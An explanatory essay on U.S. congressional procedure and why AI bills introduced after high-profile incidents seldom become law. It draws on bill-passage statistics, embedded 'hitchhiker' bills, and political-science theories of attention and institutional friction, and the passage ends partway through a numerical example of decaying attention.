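# Why AI bills multiply after high-profile incidents and rarely become law

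## How does a bill become law in Congress, and where can it stop?

When an incident draws public attention to a harm or danger from artificial intelligence, members of the U.S. Congress respond by introducing many bills, few of which become law. The incident may be a deepfake scandal, a death linked to a chatbot, a security breach or a public warning from an insider at an AI company. In a recent case, the AI bills of September 2026 had not passed by that November's election.

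Congressional procedure partly explains why many AI bills are introduced and few become law. Any member can introduce a bill alone. To become law, the bill needs the cooperation of a committee chair, the leaders of both chambers, usually 60 of the 100 senators and, in nearly every case, the president. They must all act before a two-year deadline.

Congress has two chambers. The House of Representatives has 435 voting members, all elected every two years. The Senate has two members from each state, who serve six-year terms. Both chambers must pass a bill in identical words before it can go to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual stages and notes that many bills skip some of them or take them in a different order. As an example, suppose a representative wants AI companies to report serious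 failures of their systems to a federal agency.

### Introduction and committee

Nonpartisan House attorneys help the representative put the idea into legal language. The representative may write to colleagues asking them to co-sponsor the bill, and then files it electronically or drops it into a wooden box on the House floor. Nobody votes on whether to accept the bill, which makes this the only stage where no one can stop it.

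The Speaker, who leads the House, then refers the bill to committee on the advice of the chamber's parliamentarian. Committees are standing panels of members who specialise in a field such as commerce or the courts. In the House, a bill goes to every committee whose field it touches, and one takes the lead. If the reporting bill also created a new criminal offence, it could go to two committees and need the support of both chairs. The Senate nearly always sends a bill to a single committee, based on the bill's main subject.

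Most bills get no further than committee. A committee receives far more bills than it could examine, and its chair decides which ones to take up. A chair who dislikes the reporting bill can stop it by leaving it off the agenda, without arguing against it or calling a vote. Every chair belongs to the majority party, so a sponsor from the minority depends on the goodwill of a chair from the other party.

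If the chair is interested, the committee may hold a hearing, where agencies, companies and advocacy groups give their views and answer questions. Hearings also bring a bill to the attention of other members of Congress, the public and the press, according to the Congressional Research Service. The committee doesn't have to act on a bill after a hearing, and a bill can move ahead without one.

The decisive step is the markup, where committee members propose and vote on changes, then decide by majority vote whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The chair normally picks the text and may choose a new draft over any bill already introduced. Our representative's idea could therefore advance under another member's name and a different bill number while the original bill receives no action. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the proposal to win, which is one reason most unsuccessful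 bills stall without ever being voted down.

### The House floor

A bill that clears committee goes onto a calendar, a list of bills the House may take up. Many stay on it until the Congress ends. The Speaker and the other majority leaders largely decide which bills reach a vote, and they have two main ways of bringing one up.

Most bills that get a vote in the House are considered under "suspension of the rules". This procedure limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments. Passage requires two-thirds of those voting, or 290 votes if all 435 members vote. No recent majority party has held close to 290 seats, so the procedure suits bills with broad support in both parties.

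For more contested bills, the leaders turn to the Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four. The committee writes a special rule that fixes the length of debate and usually lists the only amendments members may offer. If the House votes to adopt the rule, it takes up the bill, which needs a simple majority to pass. Just before the final vote, the minority can move to send the bill back to committee, but the motion needs votes from the majority party to succeed.

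A united majority can pass what it likes in the House, but when the majority is small, a few defections can defeat a bill. If every member votes and the other party all votes against the bill, a party with 220 seats can lose only two of its own members and still pass it. A Speaker who expects to lose three has good reason not to schedule the bill.

### The Senate floor

The Senate's majority leader has fewer tools. The leader can move that the Senate take up the reporting bill, but senators may debate that motion at length, and later the bill too. Under Senate rules, a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. Using this to delay or prevent a vote is called a filibuster, and threatening one often has the same effect as giving a speech.

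The remedy is cloture, a vote to limit debate. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate waits two session days, and then three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 senators, must agree. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before the final vote, which requires only a simple majority. So 41 senators can stop a bill that the other 59 support, even on the motion to proceed, before the Senate begins considering the bill itself.

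Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for certain tax and spending measures, lets the Senate bypass the filibuster and pass them by a simple majority. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, describes it as a separate route for measures that qualify. A requirement that companies report AI failures is neither a tax nor spending, so it would be a poor candidate.

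Cloture also takes time, even when the votes are there. A leader who spends most of a week on the reporting bill cannot spend it on judges or the budget, so the Senate does much of its work by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to take up or pass a bill, and the request is granted if nobody objects. This is the fastest way through the Senate and also the easiest to block, because a single objection is enough. A senator can place a hold on a bill by privately telling the leader in advance that they object. The leader can still bring up the bill, but must decide whether it is worth several days of floor time, and is likely to decide that a modest bill from a junior member is not.

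### One text, and the president

Sponsors often try to save time with companion bills, which are identical or similar bills introduced in the House and Senate so that committees in both chambers can work in parallel. A proposal with a companion is counted as two introduced bills, but at most one can become law because both chambers must pass the same numbered bill.

The second chamber usually accepts the first chamber's text unchanged. If it amends the text, the bill goes back to the first chamber, and the two may trade versions until one accepts the other's. They may instead appoint a conference committee, with members from each chamber, to negotiate a compromise. A majority of each chamber's negotiators must approve the result, and then both chambers vote on it but cannot amend it. The Senate may need to invoke cloture again before its vote. A bill can still fail at this stage, even though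 both chambers have passed a version of it.

The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the president signs it, it becomes law. If the president does neither, it also becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents the bill's return. In that case the bill fails, which is called a pocket veto. An ordinary veto sends the bill back to Congress, which can override it only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Overrides are rare, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress usually has to accommodate the president's position earlier in the process. A veto threat can therefore stop a bill while it is still in committee.

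### Riding on another bill

The reporting bill can become law in one other way, as part of a bill that Congress has to pass. According to the Senate's glossary, the annual bills that fund the government are an example of a *must pass bill*, and such measures often attract "riders", which are provisions on unrelated subjects. The yearly defence authorisation, which sets policy for the military, is used in the same way.

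A rider needs no floor time or cloture vote of its own. Senators who oppose it would have to hold up the whole bill to stop it, and the president cannot veto one provision and sign the rest. Riders are easier to attach in the Senate, where amendments usually do not have to concern the subject of the bill. The House requires that they do, unless the special rule waives the requirement.

The leaders and committee chairs who assemble the larger bill can still stop the proposal. They have reason to refuse a provision that would lose the defence bill more votes than it gains, because it would endanger everything else in the bill. A proposal can therefore become law when the president signs its bill, when Congress overrides a veto, or when its text passes as a few pages of a much larger law. In the last case, the bill that first contained the text usually remains unpassed when the Congress ends.

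### The two-year deadline

Each Congress lasts two years, beginning and ending on 3 January of odd-numbered years. Any bill that has not passed by the end lapses, even if it needed only one more vote to go to the president. To try again, a sponsor has to reintroduce the bill under a new number and start over in committee, possibly under a different chair.

The timing of an incident therefore matters a good deal. A bill introduced after an incident in the spring of an odd-numbered year has well over a year and a half to pass, while one introduced in September of an election year has a few weeks of business at most, because members go home to campaign. In 2026 the Speaker, Mike Johnson, put the House into a seven-week recess from mid-September, with members due back on 9 November, according to KIRO 7's *Election 2026* (2026).

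After the election, the old Congress, including members who have just lost their seats, meets in a lame-duck session until its term ends. The Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* (2026) counts 25 such sessions since 1935. They were occasional until 1998, but one has followed every congressional election since 2000. The sessions since 2000 produced 49 regular spending acts and 26 stopgap funding measures, along with annual defence authorisations. These are must-pass bills, so supporters of a proposal stuck since spring may be able to attach it to one.

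Some outgoing majorities do little in a lame-duck session. The Congressional Research Service lists 1954, 1994 and 2010 among the years when such a session followed an election that changed party control of a chamber. In 1954 only the Senate came back, and only to consider censuring Senator Joseph McCarthy. In 1994 the Senate met for two days and the House for one, to put a trade agreement into effect. The session of late 2026 also followed an election that changed control of a chamber. The House was scheduled to meet for two weeks in November and, after a Thanksgiving break, until 17 December. Republican chairs had until 3 January to pass anything on their own terms, while Democrats who expected better terms in the new year had some reason to wait.

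### Party control, 2019 to 2028

The difficulty of each step depends partly on which party holds which office. Government is unified when one party holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and divided otherwise. The table shows party control in each Congress since 2019. The seat numbers up to 2026 come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Party Divisions of the House of Representatives, 1789 to Present*, which records initial election results, and from the U.S. Senate's list. Those for 2027 come from Stevenson, and the House total is still an NBC News estimate. Senate figures count independents with the Democrats.

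| Congress | Years | President | House | Senate | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116th | 2019–20 | Trump (R) | Democratic, 235–199 | Republican, 53–47 | Divided |
| 117th | 2021–22 | Biden (D) | Democratic, 222–212 | Democratic, 50–50 | Unified |
| 118th | 2023–24 | Biden (D) | Republican, 222–213 | Democratic, 51–49 | Divided |
| 119th | 2025–26 | Trump (R) | Republican, 220–215 | Republican, 53–47 | Unified |
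| 120th | 2027–28 | Trump (R) | Democratic, 259–176 | Democratic, 56–44 | Divided |

Democrats had the majority in the evenly split Senate of 2021 because Vice President Kamala Harris could break ties. A new Congress starts on 3 January and a new president takes office on 20 January, so the periods of unified government in 2021 and 2025 each began with 17 days under the outgoing president.

Government was thus unified throughout the AI debates of 2025 and 2026, apart from those first days. Divided government returns in January 2027. Grisales (2026), in *Democrats win the Senate, setting up divided government*, reported on election night that it would last for the rest of Donald Trump's term. By 22 November, Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026) reported that the party's House majority was its largest in more than three decades.

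Neither party has held 60 Senate seats in any of these five Congresses. Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency in 2025 and 2026, but still needed seven senators from the other side to end debate on an ordinary bill. Political scientists disagree about whether divided control reduces the number of laws, but it cannot explain why AI bills failed in those two years.

From January the Democrats will need only four Republican senators for cloture, but overriding a veto will be harder. If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Philip Wallach, a scholar of Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Stevenson that coalitions of that size no longer looked inconceivable, particularly on bills that return authority from the president to Congress. Sarah Binder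 of the Brookings Institution, who studies the filibuster, said that few senators are near the ideological centre, so a bill changed enough to win four Republicans might well attract a dozen, but it could then be very different from what Democrats first proposed.

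## How many AI bills are introduced, and how many become law?

Members of Congress proposed 221 bills on AI in 2024, and four passed, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. That 1.8% success rate is close to the rate for bills on all subjects in the same Congress, about 1.7% of which became law.

### AI bills and laws since 2017

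The Stanford series lists 171 proposed AI bills for 2023 and 221 for 2024, which is almost three times the 2022 figure. That makes 392 for the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024). Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* reported in December 2023 that Congress had made new AI policy that year only through the annual defence authorisation. Adding that act to the four from 2024 gives five laws from 392 bills, or 1.3%.

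The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills containing the words "artificial intelligence" since 2017, and that fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were AI provisions in defence or spending acts. The most expansive was arguably the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which created a federal AI office and a committee to coordinate the agencies' work. Congress passed it as one division of a defence act, over President Trump's veto. None of the laws gave an agency broad authority to regulate AI.

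As of 3 August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one AI law enacted by the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025. That law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, had passed the Senate, and the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety, had passed the House. In the tracker's section on civil liberties and consumer protection, 25 of the 27 entries had not advanced past introduction. Steptoe selects bills on certain topics, so its list can't show what share of all AI bills in this Congress became law.

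### The rate for all bills

Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024) gives the number of bills introduced in each chamber and the number of laws enacted, up to 2022. Its figures include joint resolutions, which become law in the same way as bills. The table adds the two chambers' totals for bills introduced.

| Congress | Introduced | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
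| 115th (2017–18) | 11,416 | 443 | 3.9% |
| 116th (2019–20) | 14,342 | 344 | 2.4% |
| 117th (2021–22) | 15,234 | 365 | 2.4% |
| 118th (2023–24) | about 16,500 | 274 | 1.7% |
| 118th, AI bills only | 392 | about 5 | 1.3% |

The table's number of introductions for the 118th Congress is an estimate. *US Congress Legislature*, a page on the bill-tracking service LegiScan, shows 19,315 measures for those two years, but that total includes simple resolutions, which cannot become law. Bills and joint resolutions made up about 85% of LegiScan's total for the previous Congress, and the estimate assumes the same share. The number of laws comes from Legis1, a congressional news and data site.

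If AI bills had passed at the general rate in the 118th Congress, six or seven would have become law instead of five, a difference that could easily be chance. Over a longer period, from 2016 to 2024, Stanford counted 27 federal AI laws. Even if the "hundreds" of bills since 2017 numbered 999, the success rate would be 2.7%, within the range in the table. So there is little sign that AI bills fail unusually often, since a rate of a few per cent is normal.

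The 118th Congress is a low baseline for comparison. Fewer bills were signed into law than in any Congress since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024), which described repeated budget standoffs and infighting among House Republicans. At the previous Congress's rate of 2.4%, about nine of the 392 AI bills would have become law.

The general rate also includes some bills that pass very easily, such as those that honour someone or name a building. Pew Research Center classed only 30 of the first 36 laws of the 117th Congress as substantive, meaning that they changed written law, spent money or set policy, even in minor ways. Few AI bills are ceremonial, so their passage rate would probably look better if compared with the rate for substantive bills alone.

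Published success rates for the same Congress can differ widely. Rogers (2025), writing for the tracking company BillTrack50, gave the 118th a rate of 3.3%, about twice the figure in the table. He counted 636 measures as passed, including resolutions that never go to the president.

Rates taken partway through a Congress are even less reliable. By late March 2024, the 118th had enacted 42 of 11,877 bills, or 0.4%, according to PolitiFact's *Is the current Congress the least productive*. On 23 October, Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) put the total at 106 laws. The final total was 274, so about three-fifths of the laws came in roughly the last ten weeks. The 119th enacted 101 laws in its first 534 days, by Legis1's count. That is 0.6% of the 16,767 measures on LegiScan's list, but it leaves out the second half of 2026, including the lame-duck session.

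### What counts as an AI bill

The number of AI laws depends on how they are counted. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index Report gave 27 American AI laws for 2016 to 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gave 25 for 2016 to 2025, although it covered an extra year. The total fell because Stanford changed its method and began using data from Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks technology laws around the world. The new total includes the Take It Down Act of 2025, so the change must have removed at least three laws from the earlier years.

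A search for the words "artificial intelligence" picks up bills that are mostly about something else, and someone compiling a list by hand still has to decide which bills count as AI policy. Steptoe's tracker includes a bill on sports betting, for example, because it would limit bookmakers' use of AI to track wagers and target customers.

Duplicates inflate the number of introductions. The 27 entries in Steptoe's civil liberties section cover 39 bills, because 12 of them are pairs of companion bills. The NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness, accounts for four of the 39 because it has a 2025 and a 2026 version, each with a companion. Without the duplicates, the section contains 26 proposals, one of which became law. The success rate is 2.6% if you count bills and 3.8% if you count proposals. These bills are not a representative sample,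 but they show how much the counting method can change the success rate.

Removing duplicates by short title can merge separate bills. This Congress has at least two CHATBOT Acts. Representative Kevin Mullin's would stop companies from presenting chatbots as licensed professionals. Senator Ted Cruz's, listed in American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, would require parental controls on children's chatbot accounts.

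A proposal can also return in a later Congress as part of a different bill. The CREATE AI Act would have made the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, permanent in law. According to the National Law Review, negotiators left it and many other AI bills out of the defence act at the end of 2024. The research resource is now one part of the much broader American Leadership in AI Act, which the House has referred to seven committees. A count of bills would include these as two failures, or as one failure and one pending bill, even though supporters are pursuing much the same idea.

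Bills on other subjects are also introduced in large numbers and rarely become law. On one day in March 2023, Representative Andy Biggs introduced 521 funding bills, none of which advanced. That was more than all the AI bills introduced in 2023 and 2024 combined.

### How large laws hide AI provisions

Counts of enacted laws can understate the amount of AI legislation, because a single act may contain dozens of separate AI measures. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, used a database that splits long laws into their AI-related parts. It found 147 such parts in laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 came from defence authorisation acts, of which there were five in that period, and 36 came from 19 other laws. The 147 parts therefore came from about two dozen laws.

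The second part of *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) describes the same 147 items as "laws". That count and Stanford's 27 measure different things, so a reader who compared them might mistakenly think that one was badly wrong.

Experts get different totals even for the same act. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* counted 37 AI-related sections in the defence act signed in December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions. Steptoe did not include the act in its list of enacted AI laws. Depending on the source, Congress had passed one AI law, two AI laws or several dozen AI provisions by August 2026.

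The number of sections does not measure their importance. One section of an earlier defence act orders a pilot programme that uses AI to plan aerial refuelling, and AGORA counts it the same as a section that applies to every federal agency. But the defence acts are too large a part of the record to leave out. Kraus (2026) observed in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had taken place in the annual defence bill.

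This pattern is part of a much older change in Congress, which now passes fewer but much longer laws. In the 1950s it enacted an average of about 828 laws per two-year term, compared with an average of 355 in the five Congresses before the 118th, according to Roll Call. The average public law grew from 2.5 pages in 1947–48 to 24 pages in 2021–22, and the total number of pages roughly quadrupled, according to Brookings.

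### Bills enacted inside other bills

In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson (2019) looked for "hitchhikers", bills that became law inside larger ones. They explained the work for a general audience in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*.

The method resembles plagiarism detection. A computer searches enacted laws for passages that match bills from the same Congress that did not pass. In an earlier study, the same researchers applied the idea to the Affordable Care Act, the health reform law of 2010. The bill that became that law was originally seven pages long and concerned mortgage assistance for military personnel, but Congress replaced its contents with about 900 pages on health care. The researchers compared each section of the final law with the sections of other bills and found hundreds of matches, including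 some with Republican proposals, even though no Republican voted for the act.

For the larger study, researchers looked for complete bills that Congress had inserted into other bills over two decades. About half of the bills that became law did so this way. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own. Counting these inserted bills doubled the number of members who had at least one bill become law, and the additional members were more often from the minority party or outside the leadership.

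In a typical Congress, the researchers write, members introduce about 10,000 bills and about 300 become law, which is 3%. If those 300 are only half of the bills Congress enacted, as these results suggest, the true number is about 600 and the rate is 6%. Even this may be too low, because the study left out bills that became law in a later Congress and bills from which Congress took only some sections.

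More recent research suggests that hitchhiking has become more common. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) followed Senate bills that got past committee, about 550 in each Congress. The number that became law inside another measure rose from 36 in 2017–18 to 102 in 2021–22, or from 7% to 18% of the total. The share that became law on their own rose less, from 24% to 29%.

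*Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, by Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, searched all laws over 30 years for bills embedded in them and concluded that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own. Senate bills that get past committee still more often pass on their own, so many of the embedded bills probably never left committee. A tracker would show such a bill as "introduced", just like a bill that nobody took up. For example, Steptoe's list shows the SAFE BOTs Act, which would require chatbots to tell minors that they are not human, as "introduced", although the House passed its provisions in June 2026 as part of the KIDS Act.

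If AI bills become law as part of other bills as often as bills in general do, counting these cases would raise the number of AI enactments in the 118th Congress from five to about ten, and the success rate from 1.3% to 2.6%. The rate for all bills would also double, so AI bills would compare with the rest much as before. Doubling is also a crude estimate because at least one of the five laws, the 2023 defence act, is itself a broader bill that included AI provisions.

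AI bills may well become law as part of larger bills more often than average, since so much AI law is in the defence acts. In AGORA, the five defence acts enacted between 2020 and early 2025 contained about 22 AI provisions each, which would mean about 44 for the two acts of the 118th Congress. If a quarter of those had begun as separate AI bills in the same Congress, they would add 11 enactments to the original five and bring the success rate to about 4%. But the quarter is only a guess, and committees write many defence provisions themselves rather than taking them from separate bills. Settling the question would require running the text comparison on AI bills alone, since Volden and colleagues found that rates of embedding vary a good deal between policy areas.

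### Do introductions rise after incidents?

The yearly figures fit the idea that attention produces bills. The number of AI bills introduced roughly doubled in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023), from IDDP at George Washington University, linked new bills to the "generative AI craze". It noted that some of them addressed the danger of AI escaping human control, whereas earlier bills had mostly concerned matters such as discrimination and privacy.

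The congressional calendar explains only part of the increase. Members introduce more bills early in a Congress, according to GovTrack data reported by TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site, and 2023 was the first year of a new Congress. That pattern should have lowered the number of AI bills in 2024, but it rose by another 29%. Members were not simply introducing more of everything, since the total number of measures grew by only 8% between the 117th and 118th Congresses, by LegiScan's count.

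So something specific to AI led members to introduce more bills. Stanford HAI attributes the rise to AI's growing capabilities and public awareness of them. That is plausible, but ChatGPT's release was a product launch, not an incident in which AI caused or threatened harm. Yearly totals cannot separate the effect of a deepfake scandal in January from that of a lawsuit in August, or either from general excitement about the technology.

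Monthly counts would be better, and anyone could compile them from the introduction dates on Congress.gov. A sensible test would compare bills on the subject of an incident with other AI bills. Stanford's 2026 edition lists a suitable case, dated 26 August 2025, in which a teenager's suicide after conversations with an AI companion led lawmakers to pay closer attention to such products. If the suicide prompted new legislation, bills on chatbots and children should have become more common that autumn without a rise in bills on AI and copyright.

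A rise in the chatbot bills would not prove that the incident caused them. Congress is usually away in August, so bills pile up for September regardless of the news. A bill that appears three weeks after a death may have been in preparation since the spring, and the incident may have affected only when the sponsor announced it. Some bills would be companions or new versions of older ones. Researchers would also need to choose their incidents before looking at the bills, because otherwise they would tend to remember the scandals that led to legislation and overlook those that didn't.

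## How does public attention rise and fall after an incident?

Passing a bill usually takes months, so whether a bill introduced after an incident becomes law depends partly on how long people stay interested. Four influential accounts of attention to public problems all describe sudden rises, but they differ on what happens next and on how much is left once the public loses interest.

### Four accounts of attention

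In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that most American domestic problems go through an "issue-attention cycle." He was writing soon after the public had become interested in pollution, and he noticed that opinion had changed much faster than the environment had. He thought public alarm depended less on how bad a problem was than on how people and the media gain and lose interest in it.

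The cycle has five stages. In the "pre-problem" stage, only experts and interest groups worry about the problem, although conditions are often at their worst then. Next, a dramatic event, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, alarms the public. People are also confident that the country can solve the problem quickly, partly because they press political leaders to say so.

In the third stage, people gradually realise what a solution would require. It may take sacrifices as well as money, because many people benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars produce smog, for example, but millions of people want to keep driving. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, others avoid a subject they find threatening, and others get bored. By this time another problem has usually begun to alarm the public. In the last stage, the original issue gets much less attention, though interest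 occasionally revives.

Downs expected only some problems to follow this course. Those that do tend to hurt a minority of people, usually less than 15% of the population, so most people have no daily reminder of them. They result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also unexciting in themselves, or have become so, as when the riots ended and television had nothing more to show.

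The political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments take up a proposal at one time rather than another. He described three "streams" that usually flow separately: the problems officials have noticed, the proposals specialists have developed, and political conditions such as the public mood and who holds office. When the three come together, a policy window opens briefly.

An AI scandal can make officials notice a problem, but it cannot produce a workable bill or change a committee chair's mind. On Kingdon's account, a senator who drafted a chatbot bill two years before a scandal is therefore much better placed than one who starts drafting one the day after.

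Such scandals and disasters are often called focusing events. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* defines them as sudden, rare and harmful, and traces the idea to Kingdon's work. They can reveal a policy failure and mobilise people who want to fix it, but their effects vary by field.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* examined those differences by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that heavier news coverage and greater damage generally went with more attention to the underlying problem. The results depended on the politics of the field. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over a law on cleaning up spills. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, whose effects were harder to see, had less concrete results.

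The oil spill also fits Kingdon's account, because Congress had argued for 14 years and presumably had proposals ready. If the comparison applies to AI, a deepfake scandal with identifiable victims should help a bill more than an insider's warning about a future catastrophe, even if the catastrophe would be far worse.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the fourth account in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and restated it in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). They argue that a small group of officials and interest groups usually dominates policy on a subject, shares one view of it, and filters out information that doesn't fit that view. Pesticide policy, for instance, once focused on growing more food, and those in charge treated environmental damage as irrelevant. Policy changes little while the group holds together. When attention surges and a rival view takes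 hold, outsiders can gain influence, and policy may change a great deal at once. Political scientists call this pattern of long stability and sudden change "punctuated equilibrium".

Jones and Baumgartner attribute the surges to people monitoring only a few signs of trouble at a time. Their example is the abuse of prisoners by American soldiers at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The Red Cross, several soldiers and the relatives of military police had raised concerns about the treatment of detainees before CBS News broadcast photographs in 2004. For many days afterwards, Congress and the press discussed little else, and they concentrated on that one prison rather than on how the United States treated detainees in general. An incident can distort attention in this way even when it reveals a real problem, and lawmakers may then write a bill about the case everyone has seen.

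### What remains when attention fades

The institutions that a surge of attention creates are central to the last stage of Downs's cycle, though he is sometimes criticised for ignoring them. He wrote that new agencies and programmes "almost always persist" after the public has lost interest. The Office of Economic Opportunity, set up during President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty, was still running in 1972. Many of its programmes had done well, although it had far too little money to reduce poverty decisively. Downs also thought that a problem that had been through the cycle would get more attention, on average, than one the public had never discovered.

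Jones and Baumgartner expect more from a surge of attention than Downs does, whose typical result is a programme too small for the problem. If a surge breaks up the group that dominated a policy, the old policy loses its defenders, and the change in who makes the decisions can last after the public loses interest.

Birkland later argued, in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), that governments learn from the experience of several events. So an incident that produces no law may still affect the response to the next one. But attention to one danger can weaken preparations for another. Birkland found that the shift in focus after the 11 September 2001 attacks helped reduce the government's ability to manage disasters, which became obvious when Hurricane Katrina struck.

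AI policy has already produced an exception to Downs's rule about persistence. In 2023, when interest in generative AI was surging, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI that included reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. President Trump revoked it in early 2025, as Stanford HAI recounts. Neither action needed Congress. Repealing a statute would have required the same agreement between the two chambers and the president as passing one. So the difficulty of making laws, which frustrates sponsors during a surge, also makes the laws they do pass hard to repeal.

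Failed bills can leave something behind too, because later sponsors can revive their proposals, as they did with the shared AI research resource.

### Why introductions follow attention and laws lag behind

The history of Social Security, the federal pension system, shows how widely the number of bills introduced can differ from the number enacted. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) describes the decade after Congress amended the system in 1939. Presidents Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman both wanted to expand it, and committees in both chambers held hearings. Members introduced 54 bills in 1941 but only 17 in 1943, after attention had shifted to other matters. Congress enacted just two very minor changes during the decade. In August 1950, Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and extended coverage to far more people.

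Jones and colleagues attribute this pattern to "institutional friction", meaning the difficulty of getting people and institutions to agree. Agreement gets harder at each step towards a law. Getting a hearing on a bill is easier than getting a vote, and getting a bill through one chamber is easier than getting it enacted. They compare the process to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates of the earth's crust in place while pressure builds, and when the plates slip, they move a long way.

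Jones and Baumgartner put the idea into simple equations. Without friction, the response *R* is proportional to the strength of the signal *S*, so *R* = β*S*, where β is a constant. Friction subtracts a fixed amount *C*, so *R* = β*S* − *C*, and there is no response until β*S* exceeds *C*. If β is 1, and *C* is 2 for introducing a bill and 6 for passing a law, a signal of 5 will produce bills but no law.

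They considered a fixed cost unrealistic because opponents decide whether to use their power to block a proposal. Opponents may hold it back at first, but if pressure becomes very strong, some may join the winning side and push for more. In this version of the model, the cost falls as the signal grows, so the government barely responds to weak signals and overreacts to strong ones.

To test for friction, Jones and colleagues sorted news stories, hearings and laws since the late 1940s into 19 subjects and calculated the annual percentage change in each. They then measured the kurtosis of these changes, which is high when most changes are tiny and a few are enormous. Kurtosis is calculated by raising each change's distance from the average to the fourth power, which gives large changes much more weight, then averaging the results and dividing by the square of the variance. A normal distribution,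 or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3.

Suppose a government makes 100 budget decisions. If half raise the budget by 1% and half cut it by 1%, the kurtosis of the changes is 1. If 98 leave the budget the same, one raises it by 10% and one cuts it by 10%, the kurtosis is 50.

Every series in the study had a kurtosis above 3. The average was about 6 for elections, the stock market and news coverage, where friction should be low. It was 23 for hearings, laws and other parts of the policy process, and 72 for budgets. The detailed results are less consistent. In the table, the tail slope measures how quickly increases become rarer as they get larger, so a lower figure means more big jumps.

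| Annual changes in | Kurtosis | Tail slope |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* stories | 10.2 | 0.885 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 | 0.647 |
| House hearings | 29.3 | 0.575 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 | 0.507 |
| Laws | 23.8 | 0.448 |

Laws have a lower kurtosis than hearings, the opposite of what we would expect if friction were the explanation. Jones and colleagues consider kurtosis flawed because a few extreme values can dominate it, so they trust the tail slopes more. The slopes do follow the predicted order, with news coverage changing most smoothly and laws having the most big jumps.

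The study supports the idea of friction but doesn't prove it. Big jumps can also come from cascades, in which people copy one another, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two causes. A wave of AI bills might be partly a cascade, if members introduce them because their colleagues have. The study also counts laws rather than measuring how much each one changed, and the size of the jumps doesn't show how long after a rise in attention they came. The Social Security case is more direct evidence of that delay, although it is a single case.

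The 2003 study did not cover bill introductions, but Jones and Baumgartner added them two years later and ranked them as lower in friction than hearings. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson apply the same reasoning to public opinion, arguing that the public's priorities should influence low-friction activities more than those where agreement is difficult.

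Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) compared the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found that friction increased towards the later stages of policymaking in all three countries.

Jones and colleagues also found that governments enter new areas in bigger jumps than they leave old ones. They suggest that groups with a stake in a policy may slow its removal. This fits Downs's claim that programmes outlast the attention that created them.

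Friction would produce a long period with few AI laws before a major one, but Congress would also pass few if no major law were ever coming. The theory offers no way to tell these cases apart during such a period, so the small number of AI laws so far is not evidence that a major one is due.

### An example with numbers

A simple calculation shows how one incident can lead to many bills and no law. Suppose an incident raises attention to 10, and attention *t* days later is 10·exp(−*t*/30), so it halves about every 21 days. Suppose also that members think a bill is worth introducing while attention is above 2, but leaders will give it floor time only while attention is above 6. The numbers are invented, but the second threshold is higher because introducing a bill takes less effort than giving it floor time.

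Attention falls to 2 when *t* = 30·ln(10/2), or about 48 days, so members have nearly seven weeks to introduce bills. It falls to 6 when *t* = 30·ln(10/6), or about 15 days, and leaders then lose interest in a floor vote.

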